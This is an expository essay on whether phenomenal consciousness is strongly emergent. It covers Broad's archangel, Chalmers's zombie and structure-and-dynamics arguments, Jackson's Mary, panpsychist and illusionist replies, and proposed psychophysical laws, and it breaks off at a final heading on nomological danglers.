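# Whether Consciousness Is Strongly Emergent, and the Rigidity Objection

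## What strong emergence says about consciousness

Philosophers who think consciousness is strongly emergent hold that experience is a higher-level property that arises from the organisation of the brain, but that even a perfect reasoner who knew every physical fact about the brain could not deduce it. If they are right, even a finished physics would be an incomplete account of nature.

Experience nevertheless seems to follow the state and structure of the brain closely and without exception. According to the rigidity objection, a property tied this tightly to its source is hard to regard as something new, and easier to regard as an aspect of the brain state itself. (The name is unrelated to the philosopher Saul Kripke's "rigid designators", words that pick out the same thing in every possible world.) But emergentists already accept a good deal of dependence on the brain, so the strength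 of the objection depends on how much they accept and what kind.

### Experience, its base and two kinds of emergence

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, or experience. In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers (2002) writes that a system is conscious in this sense when "there is something it is like to be that system". There is something it is like to feel pain or see a ripe tomato, but there is presumably nothing it is like to be a thermostat. The base of an experience is the lower-level state from which it arises, which for a pain would be some pattern of activity in the nervous system.

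Weak emergence is the common kind. A traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Few people would expect this from the rules of driving, but it follows from how each driver brakes and accelerates, and anyone with enough patience could work it out. Chalmers's own example is cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. In some of them, small patterns called gliders form and travel across the grid. None of the rules is about gliders, but together with the starting arrangement they determine exactly where each glider will go.

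*Strong and weak emergence* (Chalmers 2006) gives the definitions that most later writers cite. A high-level phenomenon that arises from a low-level domain is weakly emergent if truths about it are "unexpected given the principles governing the low-level domain", and strongly emergent if they are "not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain". The 2002 draft omitted the requirement that the phenomenon arise from the low-level domain. Without that requirement, any truth that physics left open would count as strongly emergent, including truths about a soul that had no connection with the brain.

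Weak emergence is partly a fact about observers, as Hansen (2021) points out in *Strong Emergence and its Relation to Philosophy of Mind*, because what counts as unexpected depends on the observer. Strong emergence requires non-deducibility in principle, which is supposed to hold regardless of the observer. Taken literally, the weak definition also covers most strongly emergent phenomena, since what nobody can deduce will usually be surprising. It is clearer to reserve "weak" for properties that are surprising but deducible, as most discussions do in practice.

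Chalmers thinks there is "exactly one clear case of a strongly emergent phenomenon", namely consciousness. To explain why he counts only one, he imagines an ideal reasoner like the all-knowing intelligence described by the mathematician Laplace. He argues that if this reasoner knew every physical fact about the world and every fact about who is having which experiences, it could deduce the facts of chemistry, biology and economics. But it could not deduce the facts about experience from the physical facts alone. The claim about consciousness needs its own argument, but the thought experiment shows that a science's resistance to reduction in practice is far from enough to make what it studies strongly emergent.

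### Broad's archangel

The idea that a whole's properties can be completely determined by its parts and their arrangement, yet not be deducible from knowledge of the parts, goes back to the British emergentists. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave it its most careful early form in *The mind and its place in nature* (1925). He described wholes whose characteristic properties nobody could deduce even from complete knowledge of how their parts behave alone or in other arrangements. In his example, silver and chlorine completely determine the properties of silver chloride, in the sense that the same properties appear whenever the two combine in the right way, but a chemist of Broad's day still had to examine a sample to find out what those properties were. To rule out human limitations as the explanation, Broad imagined a mathematical archangel who could perceive the structure of atoms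 directly. If chemistry is mechanical after all, the archangel could deduce the structure of ammonia and the changes it would produce in the nose and the olfactory nerves. But he could not know that those changes would come with the smell of ammonia unless he had smelled it or someone had told him.

Broad offered the chemical case tentatively, and it did not last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces how interest in emergence declined soon after he wrote, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry began to break down the boundaries between neighbouring sciences. These advances do not undermine his argument about the smell of ammonia, because he had already granted the archangel a complete mechanical chemistry and argued that it still could not predict the smell.

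Broad and Chalmers also differ over which facts the reasoner may start from. Broad's archangel knows how the parts behave in isolation and in other wholes. Chalmers allows the reasoner all the low-level facts, including the distribution of particles and fields throughout space and time. The reasoner can therefore deduce more, so fewer phenomena count as strongly emergent. Even if the laws of atoms did not yield the laws of chemistry, someone who knew where every atom was at every moment could deduce where the molecules were. Chemistry might therefore have been emergent in Broad's sense without being strongly emergent in Chalmers's.

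### How strong the dependence is

Broad's "completely determined" corresponds to what philosophers now call supervenience. One family of properties supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels: to change the picture, one has to change some pixel. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave a stricter version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states in words and which comes out in symbols as follows, with A for the higher-level properties, B for the base properties and □ for "necessarily":

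□ ∀x ∀F∈A [ Fx → ∃G∈B ( Gx ∧ □ ∀y ( Gy → Fy ) ) ]

Let F be a throbbing headache. The formula requires that anyone with the headache is in some base state G, and that anything in state G also has the headache. It allows the headache to come from different base states in two people, or in a person and an octopus, which philosophers call multiple realisation.

The rest depends on whether the boxes express metaphysical or nomological necessity. A truth is metaphysically necessary if it holds in every possible world. Most philosophers think "water is H2O" is such a truth, because if the rivers of another world held a different clear liquid, that liquid would not be water. A truth is nomologically necessary if it holds in every world that shares our laws of nature. "Copper expands when heated" is necessary only in this weaker sense if the laws could have been otherwise, as is usually thought.

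Weakly emergent properties normally supervene with metaphysical necessity. For example, once the pixels are in place, the picture exists without any further law. Strongly emergent properties, on the standard account, supervene only with nomological necessity. Chalmers accepts that in the actual world, duplicating a person's brain state would also duplicate their experience. But he thinks the same physical state might come with no experience in a world with different laws. The connection in our world therefore rests on its own fundamental laws, which he calls psychophysical laws.

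Weak and strong emergentists may expect the same correlations between brain and experience in our world, but they disagree about other possible worlds, which nobody can observe.

Not every strong emergentist accepts this account of the dependence. Some philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition hold that laws follow from the essences of things and could not have been different. On their view, a strongly emergent property would supervene on its base in every possible world and still be something over and above it. Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong allow for a looser dependence. They treat emergence as a causal process that takes time, and if the causation involves chance, the same base could sometimes fail to produce the same result. Views called "strong emergence" therefore differ greatly in how tightly they tie the emergent property to its base, and an objection that assumes tight dependence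 does not apply equally to all of them.

### A second definition: new causal powers

Jessica Wilson's *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021) defines strong emergence by what the emergent property can do, rather than by what a reasoner could deduce, as in the account so far. *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson 2024) restates the definition. A feature S is strongly emergent from a base feature P on a given occasion if S depends materially on P at that time, with no new substance involved, and S has "at least one token power not identical with any token power of P".

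A feature's "power" here is just the contribution it makes to what a thing brings about. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass, so the two features have different powers. A "token" power is one that a particular feature has on a particular occasion. Suppose that thirst is strongly emergent in Wilson's sense. Then when a thirsty woman reaches for a glass, her thirst contributes something to the movement that the underlying state of her brain could not have contributed in its own right. This conflicts with causal closure, the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.

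Wilson gives a matching definition of weak emergence, on which a weakly emergent feature has some of the powers of its base and no others. The woman's thirst would then be distinct from her exact neural state because it has fewer powers. If a few neurons had fired differently, she would still have been thirsty and would still have reached for the glass.

Writers often conflate the two definitions of strong emergence, but a property can meet Chalmers's and fail Wilson's. Suppose the sight of a rose puts someone's visual cortex into a certain state, and a fundamental law adds an experience of red that nobody could deduce from that state. Suppose too that the experience has no effects, because the neurons alone cause the person to say "what a red rose", reach for it and later remember it. This is epiphenomenalism, a view with which Frank Jackson, Kim and Chalmers have each expressed some sympathy.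 The experience is then strongly emergent by Chalmers's definition but not by Wilson's, which requires new powers. It is not weakly emergent in her sense either, because that requires at least one power. In *Metaphysical Emergence*, a review of Wilson's book, Ney (2022) notes that Wilson intends her strong version to exclude epiphenomenalism as well as physicalism.

Strong emergence may also produce new behaviour without new qualities. Chalmers distinguishes the two, and his candidate for emergent behaviour comes from quantum mechanics. On some interpretations, a physical system changes abruptly when it is measured, and only certain large-scale arrangements count as measurements. Such an arrangement would affect particles in ways that the ordinary low-level laws do not predict. But no new quality would appear, and someone who knew every physical fact, including the measurement outcomes, would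 have nothing left to deduce. Though Chalmers does not claim that this actually happens, the example is enough to show that new behaviour and new qualities are separate additions to physics.

Wilson thinks that non-deducibility is the wrong test for strong emergence. She objects that it uses a difference in what people can know to track a difference in the world, and that deduction can also fail for artificial complex systems where nobody suspects anything beyond physics. This seems right about prediction in scientific practice, where equations may have no tidy solution. It has less force against Chalmers, because his ideal reasoner may simulate a system step by step for as long as it takes, and so could deduce the gliders in the Game of Life. The better reason for keeping the definitions apart is that they need different evidence. An argument that experience is not deducible does not establish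 whether experience affects any neurons, and it would still stand if experience were proved to have no effect on them.

Choosing a definition of strong emergence does not settle whether consciousness is strongly emergent. Wilson argues that strong emergence is coherent and thinks that free will is probably an example of it. But she finds the best-known arguments that consciousness is also an example unsuccessful, and thinks that at least some conscious states are plausibly weakly emergent.

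### The rival positions

Strong emergentists agree with physicalists that experience depends on the brain, and with dualists that it is something more than the brain's physical workings. Physicalists and dualists each reject or reinterpret one of these claims.

Identity theorists hold that a pain is a certain brain state, as water is H2O. On this view, the pain does not arise from the brain state, and neither could exist without the other in any possible world, because they are the same thing.

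Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role. For example, they count a state as pain if injury tends to cause it and it tends to cause wincing and attempts to get help. Different physical states can fill this role, just as one program can run on different machines. One could tell from a complete physical description whether anything fills the role, so a functionalist about experience thinks there is no further fact about experience that could be strongly emergent.

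Panpsychists place experience, or some simpler forerunner of it, in the basic constituents of matter. Galen Strawson leans toward this view because he is dissatisfied with strong emergence. He argues that if nothing in the base explains why experience should appear, then its appearance is a miracle every time. Hansen reports that Strawson thinks a law connecting the base to experience only makes the miracle regular.

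Substance dualists such as Descartes take the mind to be a non-physical thing. Most emergentists recognise only physical things, some of which have non-physical properties. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that the bearer of an emergent experience must be something other than the body, because fundamental laws are unlikely to mention anything with vague boundaries and living bodies have vague boundaries. Emergentists who accept a separate mind on such grounds still deny that it could exist without the body on which it depends.

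## The argument that experience cannot be deduced from physics

Someone who claims that an ideal reasoner with every physical fact could not work out what another person feels needs a better reason than that nobody has managed it yet. The main argument for strong emergence appeals to the kind of information that physics provides. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, takes it one step at a time, and the steps come to three premises and a conclusion:

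1. Physical theories describe the world in terms of structure and dynamics.
2. All that anyone can deduce from such a description is more structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about experience are not just truths about structure and dynamics.
4. Therefore nobody could deduce truths about experience from physical truths, even in principle.

"Structure" means the arrangement of things in space and time and the mathematical form of their states. "Dynamics" means how those states change. Physicists specify which values electric charge can have and how a particle with a given charge acts on others, but not what charge is in itself. Chalmers expects the same of any future theory, because physicists introduce new properties to explain how things move and change. He is therefore not persuaded by Thomas Nagel's suggestion that we may be like the early Greek philosophers, who could not have understood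 how matter could be energy. A revolution in physics would bring new structures and dynamics, but deducing experience from them would be as hard as before.

The second premise fits the reductions that have succeeded. Water boils when heating makes its molecules move fast enough to escape, so anyone who knows how the molecules behave can work out that the water is boiling. Chalmers thinks every such deduction needs a "conceptual hook". The concept of life, for instance, is roughly that of something that grows, feeds and reproduces, so a description of an organism's mechanisms can show that it is alive. He finds no such hook in the concept of pain. However much one learns about an organism's nerve cells firing and muscles contracting, one can still ask whether it is in pain.

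Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers have found a problem with how Chalmers words this premise. Elsewhere, he defines spatial terms by the role of space in causing spatial experiences. If "distance" means something like "whatever causes experiences of distance", then a statement about distance already carries information about experience, and the premise is trivially false. Roelofs, in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, argues that a small and well-motivated change to the premise avoids this result. The problem seems to be one of wording, since information about spatial experience would not help the reasoner deduce pain or the smell of ammonia.

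The third premise is a more natural one to resist, because experience has structure too. Orange looks more like red than like blue, and a chord contains several notes at once. Perhaps the reasoner could find the same pattern of similarities in the visual cortex and deduce the experiences from it. Chalmers answers that similarities between experiences are similarities in how they feel, and that someone could know the whole neural pattern without knowing that anyone felt anything. Even a perfect match between the two patterns would be a correlation, and the reasoner couldn't discover it without already knowing about the experiences.

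### Zombies

A philosophical zombie is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a conscious person that winces and complains as the person would but has no experience. Chalmers asks only whether this idea contains a contradiction, as the idea of a five-sided square does. He does not think that zombies exist, or that they could exist under our laws of nature. If the physical facts implied the facts about experience, the idea of a zombie would contain a contradiction, and an ideal reasoner would find it.

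For the claim that experience is not deducible, this is enough. But Chalmers also wants to show that experience is something more than the physical world. Let P be all the microphysical truths about the universe, and let Q be some truth about experience, such as that a certain person is in pain. The argument then runs:

1. P & ¬Q is conceivable.
2. If P & ¬Q is conceivable, then it is metaphysically possible.
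3. If P & ¬Q is metaphysically possible, then physicalism is false.
4. Therefore physicalism is false.

Kripke's version of the idea is that God, after making the physical world, would have had more work to do to ensure that it contained consciousness.

Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They rely on the identity theorist's comparison of pain with water. Nobody could discover by reflection alone that water is H2O, and the same may be true of the identity between a pain and a brain state. The gap would then be in our knowledge, not in nature. These physicalists accept that experience cannot be deduced from physics but deny that it arises from the brain state, because they take the two to be identical.

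Chalmers thinks the comparison fails. A complete physical description of the world would reveal which substance fills the lakes and falls as rain, so the ideal reasoner could deduce from it that water is H2O, but not that pain is a certain brain state. Elsewhere in science, when a principle connects two things and follows from nothing deeper, we call it a fundamental law. The physicalist instead calls the connection between pain and the brain state an identity, which Chalmers considers closer to assuming the conclusion than to arguing for it.

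He also has a more technical reply. People who imagine that water is not H2O have in mind a possible world with a different liquid in its rivers, and their only mistake is to call that liquid water. If zombies are a similar case, people who imagine them also have a possible world in mind but may be misdescribing it. One possibility is that its inhabitants have experience after all. But the mistake about water is possible only because a liquid can seem like water without being water, and anything that feels like pain is pain. The other possibility is that the world has the same physical structure as ours but a different intrinsic nature. Then experience in our world depends on the intrinsic nature of matter, which is close to what panpsychists believe.

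Physicalists who want to avoid both results have to say that no possible world matches the thought of a zombie. In *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers calls the truths they would need "strong necessities" and argues that there are no plausible examples of them elsewhere. David Papineau objects that what we can conceive has nothing to do with what is possible. On Kripke's view, for example, it is necessary that Owen Papineau is David Papineau's father, and no fact about conceivability explains why. Chalmers replies that we can know by reflection that if Owen is David's father, he is necessarily so, and that the only other thing needed is the ordinary fact that Owen is David's father. He sees no similar way to break down the supposed necessity that links brains to experience.

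### Phenomenal concepts

Other physicalists grant that experience is a special case and try to explain why by appealing to phenomenal concepts, the concepts we use when we think about an experience in terms of how it feels. Brian Loar holds that we apply such a concept by recognising the state directly ("that sort of thing again"), without relying on a description of it. The neuroscientist's concept of the same state comes from theory. If this is right, we should expect to be unable to reason from one concept to the other, even if both refer to the same brain state.

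Chalmers replies that when a recognitional concept and a theoretical concept refer to the same thing, they normally do so through some contingent feature of it. A birdwatcher may recognise a species by its song and a geneticist by its DNA, and both can be thinking of the same species because it happens to have that song. Loar denies that phenomenal concepts work through any such intermediate feature. If so, Chalmers argues, ordinary examples like this one give no reason to think that a phenomenal concept and a physical one could refer to the same thing. Christopher Hill offers a related explanation, which traces the gap to the different roles that the two kinds of concept play in our thinking. Chalmers answers that any intuition about what is possible, even a correct one, could have a psychological explanation, so Hill's explanation does not show that this intuition is mistaken.

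This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that explaining the zombie intuition refutes it. But the physicalist may be making a weaker claim, that we would find zombies conceivable whether or not experience was physical. If so, their conceivability is poor evidence either way, and we must decide on other grounds, such as the simplicity of a world without extra laws. This reply weakens the inference from non-deducibility to strong emergence more than the other physicalist replies do, because it fully accepts the non-deducibility.

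### Mary

Frank Jackson's story of Mary makes the point without zombies. In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) defends a version in which Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where books and television lectures have taught her everything physical there is to know, including completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology. Then she leaves and sees a ripe tomato. She seems to learn what it is like to see red. If so, her complete physical knowledge left out a fact.

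Jackson argues that the problem for physicalism is what Mary learns about other people. All along, their experiences had a feature that was conspicuous to them and hidden from her. A physicalist can accept that she also learns facts about her own experience of red, because there were no such facts to know before her release. Nor had she just been slow to draw conclusions, since she will not say on leaving the room that she could have worked it out with a little more logic.

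David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow reply that Mary gains new abilities but learns no new facts. She can now imagine and remember seeing red, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle acquires a skill. Jackson asks us to suppose that she once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. When she sees the tomato, she wonders whether she really knows what other people experience or is generalising from one case. Her abilities are the same throughout, so she must be wondering about something else, presumably a fact. Jackson admits that this is not a proof, but Lewis and Nemirow still have to explain away a question that Mary could sensibly ask.

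Paul Churchland objected that if the argument refutes physicalism, it also refutes dualism, because black-and-white lectures on dualism would not tell Mary what red looks like either. Jackson replied that Mary could learn all of physics from such lectures, but that a dualist has no reason to think she could learn all the facts about experience that way. His reply assumes that physics concerns only the kind of fact that a black-and-white lecture can convey, which is close to the premise about structure and dynamics.

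Jackson later gave up the conclusion. In *Mind and Illusion*, he writes that he has "capitulated" because he thinks the scientific case for physicalism is strong enough to show that the argument goes wrong somewhere. But he does not adopt the comparison with water. He argues that if the facts about molecules did not imply that a gas has a temperature, we would have no reason to say that it had one, since the energy of the molecules explains everything the gas does. In the same way, physicalists who believe in experiences that the physical facts do not imply go beyond their own evidence. He still agrees with Chalmers that physicalism requires experience to be deducible in principle, but he now thinks that Mary could deduce it.

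His diagnosis begins by observing that when we attend to an experience of a tomato, we find only qualities that the tomato seems to have. The experience represents something as red but need not be red itself, just as a story about a dragon does not require a dragon. So the special redness that Mary seems to discover in people's experiences is an illusion, and there was no such property for her to miss.

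The emergentist can answer with Chalmers's distinction between two senses of "represent". In the functional sense, a system represents a red tomato if it responds to one appropriately. The physical facts settle whether it does, but they leave open whether the system has any experience. In the other sense, to represent a red tomato is to have an experience as of one, so the problem of deducing experience from physics remains. Jackson accepts that he must also explain how seeing a red tomato differs from merely believing that one is there, since a belief represents too. If his explanation appeals only to what the state represents and what it does, the emergentist will say that it covers only the functional sense.

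### Denying that there is anything further to explain

Illusionists go further than Jackson and hold that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not. Daniel Dennett, the best-known illusionist, concedes that there seems to be "phenomenology", his word for felt experience, but denies that it follows that there really is any. On his view, science then has only to explain why people believe and report that they have it. If Dennett is right, the third premise is false, because no truths about experience remain once we have explained what the brain does.

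Strawson (2006), in *Realistic Monism*, calls the denial of experience the strangest denial in the history of human thought. He argues that seeming to have rich experience just is having it. A straight stick can seem bent in water, but an apparent agony is bad enough to count as agony. An illusionist will reply that "seem" need mean no more than a tendency to judge and report, which a system could have without feeling anything. Chalmers thinks this reply assumes what the illusionist has to prove, that only behaviour and dispositions need explaining. He accepts that explaining other people's reports might remove the reason those reports give us to believe in their experience, but each person would still have a reason from their own case.

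Chalmers admits that at this point the dispute usually comes down to intuition. If illusionism were true, consciousness would not be strongly emergent, since there would be nothing to emerge. But accepting illusionism means giving up a belief that most people hold more firmly than any theory of the brain, so the argument for it would have to be exceptionally strong.

### Biological emergence and past reductions

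Some scientists accept that consciousness is emergent but see no need for a special kind of emergence. Feinberg and Mallatt (2020), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, trace it through three levels. Life appeared around 3.7 billion years ago, and simple nervous systems around 580 million years ago. Between 560 and 520 million years ago, some animals evolved brains with many kinds of neuron (perhaps more than 100,000 neurons in all), detailed maps of the body and the outside world, and dense two-way connections between levels of processing. Feinberg and Mallatt think these features produce experience in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods such as the octopus, and that consciousness differs from other emergent properties only in degree.

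A strong emergentist could accept all of this history. Neuron counts, maps and feedback loops are all structure and dynamics, so the list may correctly describe the base of experience even if the experience cannot be deduced from it. Feinberg and Mallatt allow that an "experiential" or epistemic gap remains, though it does not trouble them. Their position is therefore closer to that of physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts than to the view that Mary could work out what red looks like.

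Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, divides the problem into why a complete description of the brain differs from having the experience and why a given brain state feels the way it does. He holds that ordinary biological emergence can explain both, and objects that strong emergence inevitably leads to dualism. Chalmers would not deny this, since he calls his own position "naturalistic dualism". Anyone who accepts the argument from structure and dynamics already accepts dualism as its conclusion, so Feinberg's objection counts against the argument only if there is independent reason to think dualism false.

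The history of science may give us reason to doubt the claim that experience cannot be deduced from physics. Broad's doubts about chemistry and the vitalists' belief that life was irreducible did not last, and neuroscience may overturn this claim too. Dennett imagines a vitalist who insists that a "hard problem" of life remains after we have explained every biological function. We would think this vitalist confused, and Dennett thinks the defender of irreducible experience is confused in the same way.

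Chalmers replies that real vitalists hardly ever argued like this. They doubted that any physical mechanism could perform growth or reproduction, and when biologists found the mechanisms, there was nothing left to explain. Broad, himself a vitalist, thought that life needed a non-mechanical explanation, but he also thought that being alive simply meant behaving in certain ways. He did not think the same of experience. The past reductions are evidence that physical science can explain what things do, which proponents of the argument from structure and dynamics already accept. They give us good reason to distrust a bare feeling that some reduction is impossible, but they are weaker evidence against someone who can specify beforehand which facts will resist reduction, and why.

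### From "not deducible" to "strongly emergent"

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that experience is strongly emergent, because a strongly emergent property must also arise from the base, and panpsychists deny that experience arises from anything wholly without experience. They welcome the premise that physics describes only structure. The physicist Arthur Eddington, whom Strawson quotes at length, compared physical knowledge to readings on instrument dials, attached to an unknown background. In the case of our own brains, we know that this background includes consciousness. Eddington thought it "rather silly" to suppose that the rest of the background was of a kind inconsistent with thought and then to wonder where thought came from.

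Panpsychists can accept the zombie argument against ordinary physicalism without accepting strong emergence. Bruentrup explains in *Emergent Panpsychism* that many of them say a zombie copies only the structure of a person. On this view, a complete copy would also include the intrinsic nature of the person's matter, and would have to be conscious. Experience would then follow from the full truth about the base, but not from the part physicists describe.

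Strawson argues against strong emergence by contrasting experience with liquidity. No single water molecule is liquid, but once we understand that the molecules slide past one another, we see why a large number of them make a liquid. The explanation involves only shape, mass, motion and the like. He thinks getting experience from matter without experience is quite different, and compares it to making something extended in space out of points that have no size. If Y emerges from X, he argues, there must be something about X, and X alone, in virtue of which Y emerges. Otherwise the emergence is brute, and even God could not understand it. To the objection that every explanation stops somewhere, Strawson replies that the most basic things may have their properties for no reason, but one thing cannot emerge from another for no reason.

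Panpsychism may also need a brute step, though that would not remove the difficulty for emergentism. A person has one unified experience, and it is hard to see why billions of tiny experiences in the brain's particles should add up to it. According to Goff, this combination is arguably as unintelligible as the emergence that Strawson rejects. Bruentrup takes seriously a version of panpsychism that accepts this and treats unified experience as strongly emergent from simpler experiences.

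The emergentist can reply directly by accepting that nothing in the base makes the emergence intelligible and appealing to fundamental laws. Chalmers points out that Newton's physics has no further link explaining how one mass attracts another. The law of gravitation is basic, and he suggests that laws connecting brain states with experience could be basic too. Strawson defines a miracle as a violation of a law of nature, so experience that appears in accordance with a law would not be a miracle. He could still object that experience would then depend on the brain together with a law, and not on the brain alone. An emergentist like Chalmers can agree, since he already understands the dependence that way.

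## The laws that would link brain states to experience

If nobody could deduce an experience from the state of the brain, something else must explain why touching a hot pan causes pain rather than the smell of ammonia. Emergentists usually say that a law of nature does. The law would have to be fundamental, because anyone who could derive it from the laws of physics could also deduce the experience.

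Broad sorted material things into orders, with the things in each higher order made up of things from the order below. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he distinguished the laws that hold within an order from "trans-ordinal" laws, which connect neighbouring orders. Under a trans-ordinal law, lower-order things that combine in certain proportions and a certain arrangement always form a whole with a certain non-deducible property. Broad saw nothing unscientific in such laws, since chemists who had learned one from a sample could use it, like any other law, to make predictions and design experiments. Samuel Alexander, a fellow emergentist, thought that emergent qualities cannot be explained and that investigators should accept them with "natural piety".

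Chalmers's psychophysical laws play the same part, but he invokes them only for what he thinks physics cannot explain. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he proposes treating experience as a basic feature of the world alongside mass and charge. His precedent comes from the nineteenth century, when Maxwell and others could not explain electromagnetic phenomena mechanically and so added charge and electromagnetic forces to the list of basic things. Similarly, Chalmers would leave the laws of physics as they are and add laws about which physical processes come with which experiences. The precedent is imperfect because physicists can measure charge by its effects on moving bodies, whereas Chalmers's extra laws would make no difference to how any body moves.

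### What a law would have to specify

Neither Broad nor Chalmers wrote down a complete law of this kind. The philosopher Dean Zimmerman has described what one would have to contain. As Philip Woodward reports in *Explaining the Ontological Emergence of Consciousness*, it would have to specify the conditions under which an experience arises, which experience it is and which object has it. A single law might look like this:

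□ ∀x ∀t [ B(x, t) → E(s(x), t) ]

The box stands for necessity under our laws of nature. B is the input, a state of some physical system x at time t, and E is the output, an experience such as a throbbing pain. The bearer, s(x), is whatever has the experience when x is in that state, which might be the whole animal, its brain or something else. The threshold separates systems that fall under some law of this form from systems, such as thermostats, that fall under none. A brain can be in far more states than anyone could list, so a useful theory would also need a general rule for getting from B to E, just as Newton's formula for gravitation covers every pair of masses.

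Woodward tries to fill in these blanks, starting with a comparison of two things people can do together. Ten people can lift a car because each of them can lift part of its weight. They can also found a club, but none of them could have founded a tenth of it alone, so the power to found it belongs to the group. Woodward thinks that basic particles have a collective power of the second sort to generate consciousness. He then has to explain how particles exercise this power together, when they do so, what has the resulting experience, and why it is that experience rather than another. He calls these the collaboration, threshold, subject and specificity problems.

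The founders of a club collaborate by talking to each other and sharing an intention, which particles cannot do. Woodward suggests that quantum entanglement might replace communication, since entangled particles can behave as a single system even when they are far apart. He offers this tentatively and refers readers to a sceptical paper by Christof Koch and Klaus Hepp. If the suggestion fails, he says, emergentists will have to posit some unknown relation that unifies the particles. Positing such a relation would not explain how the particles are unified.

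Some entangled systems are presumably not conscious, so the law needs a further condition. Woodward wants to avoid setting this threshold too low or too high. If a feedback loop were enough, a toilet cistern with a float valve would be conscious. If the condition were a cortex and a thalamus connected in a particular way, a fundamental law would mention details of mammalian anatomy, and it would be a strange coincidence that evolution had produced exactly those details.

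Woodward's answer draws on the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, who noticed that the brain resolves some conflicts unconsciously and others consciously. When a ventriloquist speaks, the audience's brains reconcile the direction of the sound with the sight of the dummy's moving mouth before anyone is aware of a mismatch. But someone carrying a hot plate to the table feels both the urge to drop it and the urge to get it there. Woodward proposes that consciousness arises when a system has several interacting channels from the senses to behaviour, organised like those in a central nervous system, and contains subsystems that can prompt conflicting actions. He does not know how many channels or subsystems this takes, but he thinks two or three would be a tidy number, unlike fourteen.

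This may be a good guess about what consciousness does for an animal, but it is hard to imagine as the wording of a fundamental law. Woodward requires "something like signal-processing" between the senses and behaviour and admits he is not sure what would count. He hopes the sudden transitions in some complex systems will supply a sharp boundary.

Zimmerman uses the argument from vague boundaries to conclude that the subject of experience must be non-physical. Woodward replies that even if it is vague whether a particle belongs to someone's nervous system, it is not vague whether the particle is helping to generate their experience at a given moment. The subject could then be the object made up of exactly the particles that are helping.

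He is not fully satisfied with this, and asks us to imagine three particles scattered across the universe, each accompanied by the same changing sequence of colours. We could say that the three particles had the colours, and would have no reason to say that one scattered object did. The particles in a brain are closer together, but Woodward thinks they are still only a collection. For a single subject to have the experience, the particles must form a new individual. Timothy O'Connor and Jonathan Jacobs suggest that such an individual has an ingredient of its own, a "thin particular", that makes it one thing. Woodward acknowledges that his emergentism, though it still needs no immaterial mind, shares with dualism the claim that conscious subjects are fundamental additions to the world.

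The simplest explanation of why people have the particular experiences they do would be that each type of particle contributes one quality, such as blue or pain. Woodward points out that this leaves out how the qualities are combined. Someone looking at a blue square and a red circle sees the same colours and shapes as someone looking at a red square and a blue circle, but in different combinations. Multiple realisation is another problem. Experiences go with patterns of neural activity that different brains carry out in different ways, so the trigger for a particle's power would have to be a long list of alternative arrangements, which a fundamental power should not need.

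Woodward therefore attributes the power to produce particular experiences to the emergent subject, which responds to the brain's activity as a whole. He compares this to interpreting that activity. But if the subject responds to one pattern with red and to another with blue, there must be a rule that matches patterns to colors, and that rule is the psychophysical law he set out to find. His account has the advantage that the rule can refer directly to neural functions and does not have to list arrangements of particles.

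### Laws at a moment and causes over time

Woodward assumes that the brain causes experience, whereas the standard view treats the link between them as holding at a single moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Brian McLaughlin's definition of an emergent property, which requires that the property supervene nomologically on its base and that at least some of the principles linking the two be fundamental laws. The second condition excludes ordinary regularities such as copper's expansion when heated, which physicists can derive from the behaviour of atoms without a basic law about copper.

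Early emergentists did not explain the link in much detail, but they were clear that it had no exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia summarises their view as holding that the new layer "invariably appears" given the right structure. Megill (2013), in *A defense of emergence*, agrees. If pain emerges when C-fibres (the nerve fibres philosophers traditionally use as their example) fire, then it emerges every time they fire. Megill also argues that emergent experiences are physical properties, so believing in laws without exceptions does not require dualism.

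O'Connor and Wong defended the causal alternative in 2005. O'Connor argues that if an experience is a basic feature of the world, its appearance in the right circumstances should have a causal explanation, and he takes its causes to come before it. They include the person's earlier experiences as well as the earlier state of the brain. The two models can be written side by side:

- Link at a moment: if B at t, then E at t.
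- Causal link: Pr( E at t + δ | B at t, and earlier experiences H ) = p.

Here δ is the delay and p is the probability that the experience follows, which may be less than 1. Suppose the delay is a tenth of a second and two people's brains are in exactly the same state at noon, but a tenth of a second earlier only one person's brain was in the state that causes pain. At noon that person is in pain and the other is not. Supervenience at a moment therefore fails, although each person's experience may still depend entirely on their recent physical history. If the causation also involves chance, even two people with identical physical histories could have different experiences.

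The laws linking brain states to experience could be probabilistic. Half the atoms in a sample of radium-226 decay in about 1,600 years, but no known law fixes when a particular atom will decay. An emergentist can therefore replace Broad's exceptionless laws with probabilistic ones.

The models would be difficult to tell apart by timing experiences. People become aware of a flash some time after the light reaches the eye, but supporters of either model would expect this delay, because the brain needs time to process the light. A delay between the completion of the base and the start of the experience would be evidence for the causal model. But researchers look for the base of an experience among the brain activity that accompanies it, so they would be inclined to count whatever was happening when the experience began as part of the base. And if δ is very small and p is 1, the two models predict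 almost the same correlations.

The choice may matter more for whether experience has any effects. In *Causal emergence and epiphenomenal emergence*, Baysan argues that a property cannot both follow necessarily from its base under the laws of nature and have causal powers that the base lacks. Baysan concludes that strong emergence comes in two varieties, one with new causal powers and one without. If this is right, emergentists who insist that the same brain state always brings the same experience may have to accept that the experience has no effects.

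### Nomological danglers

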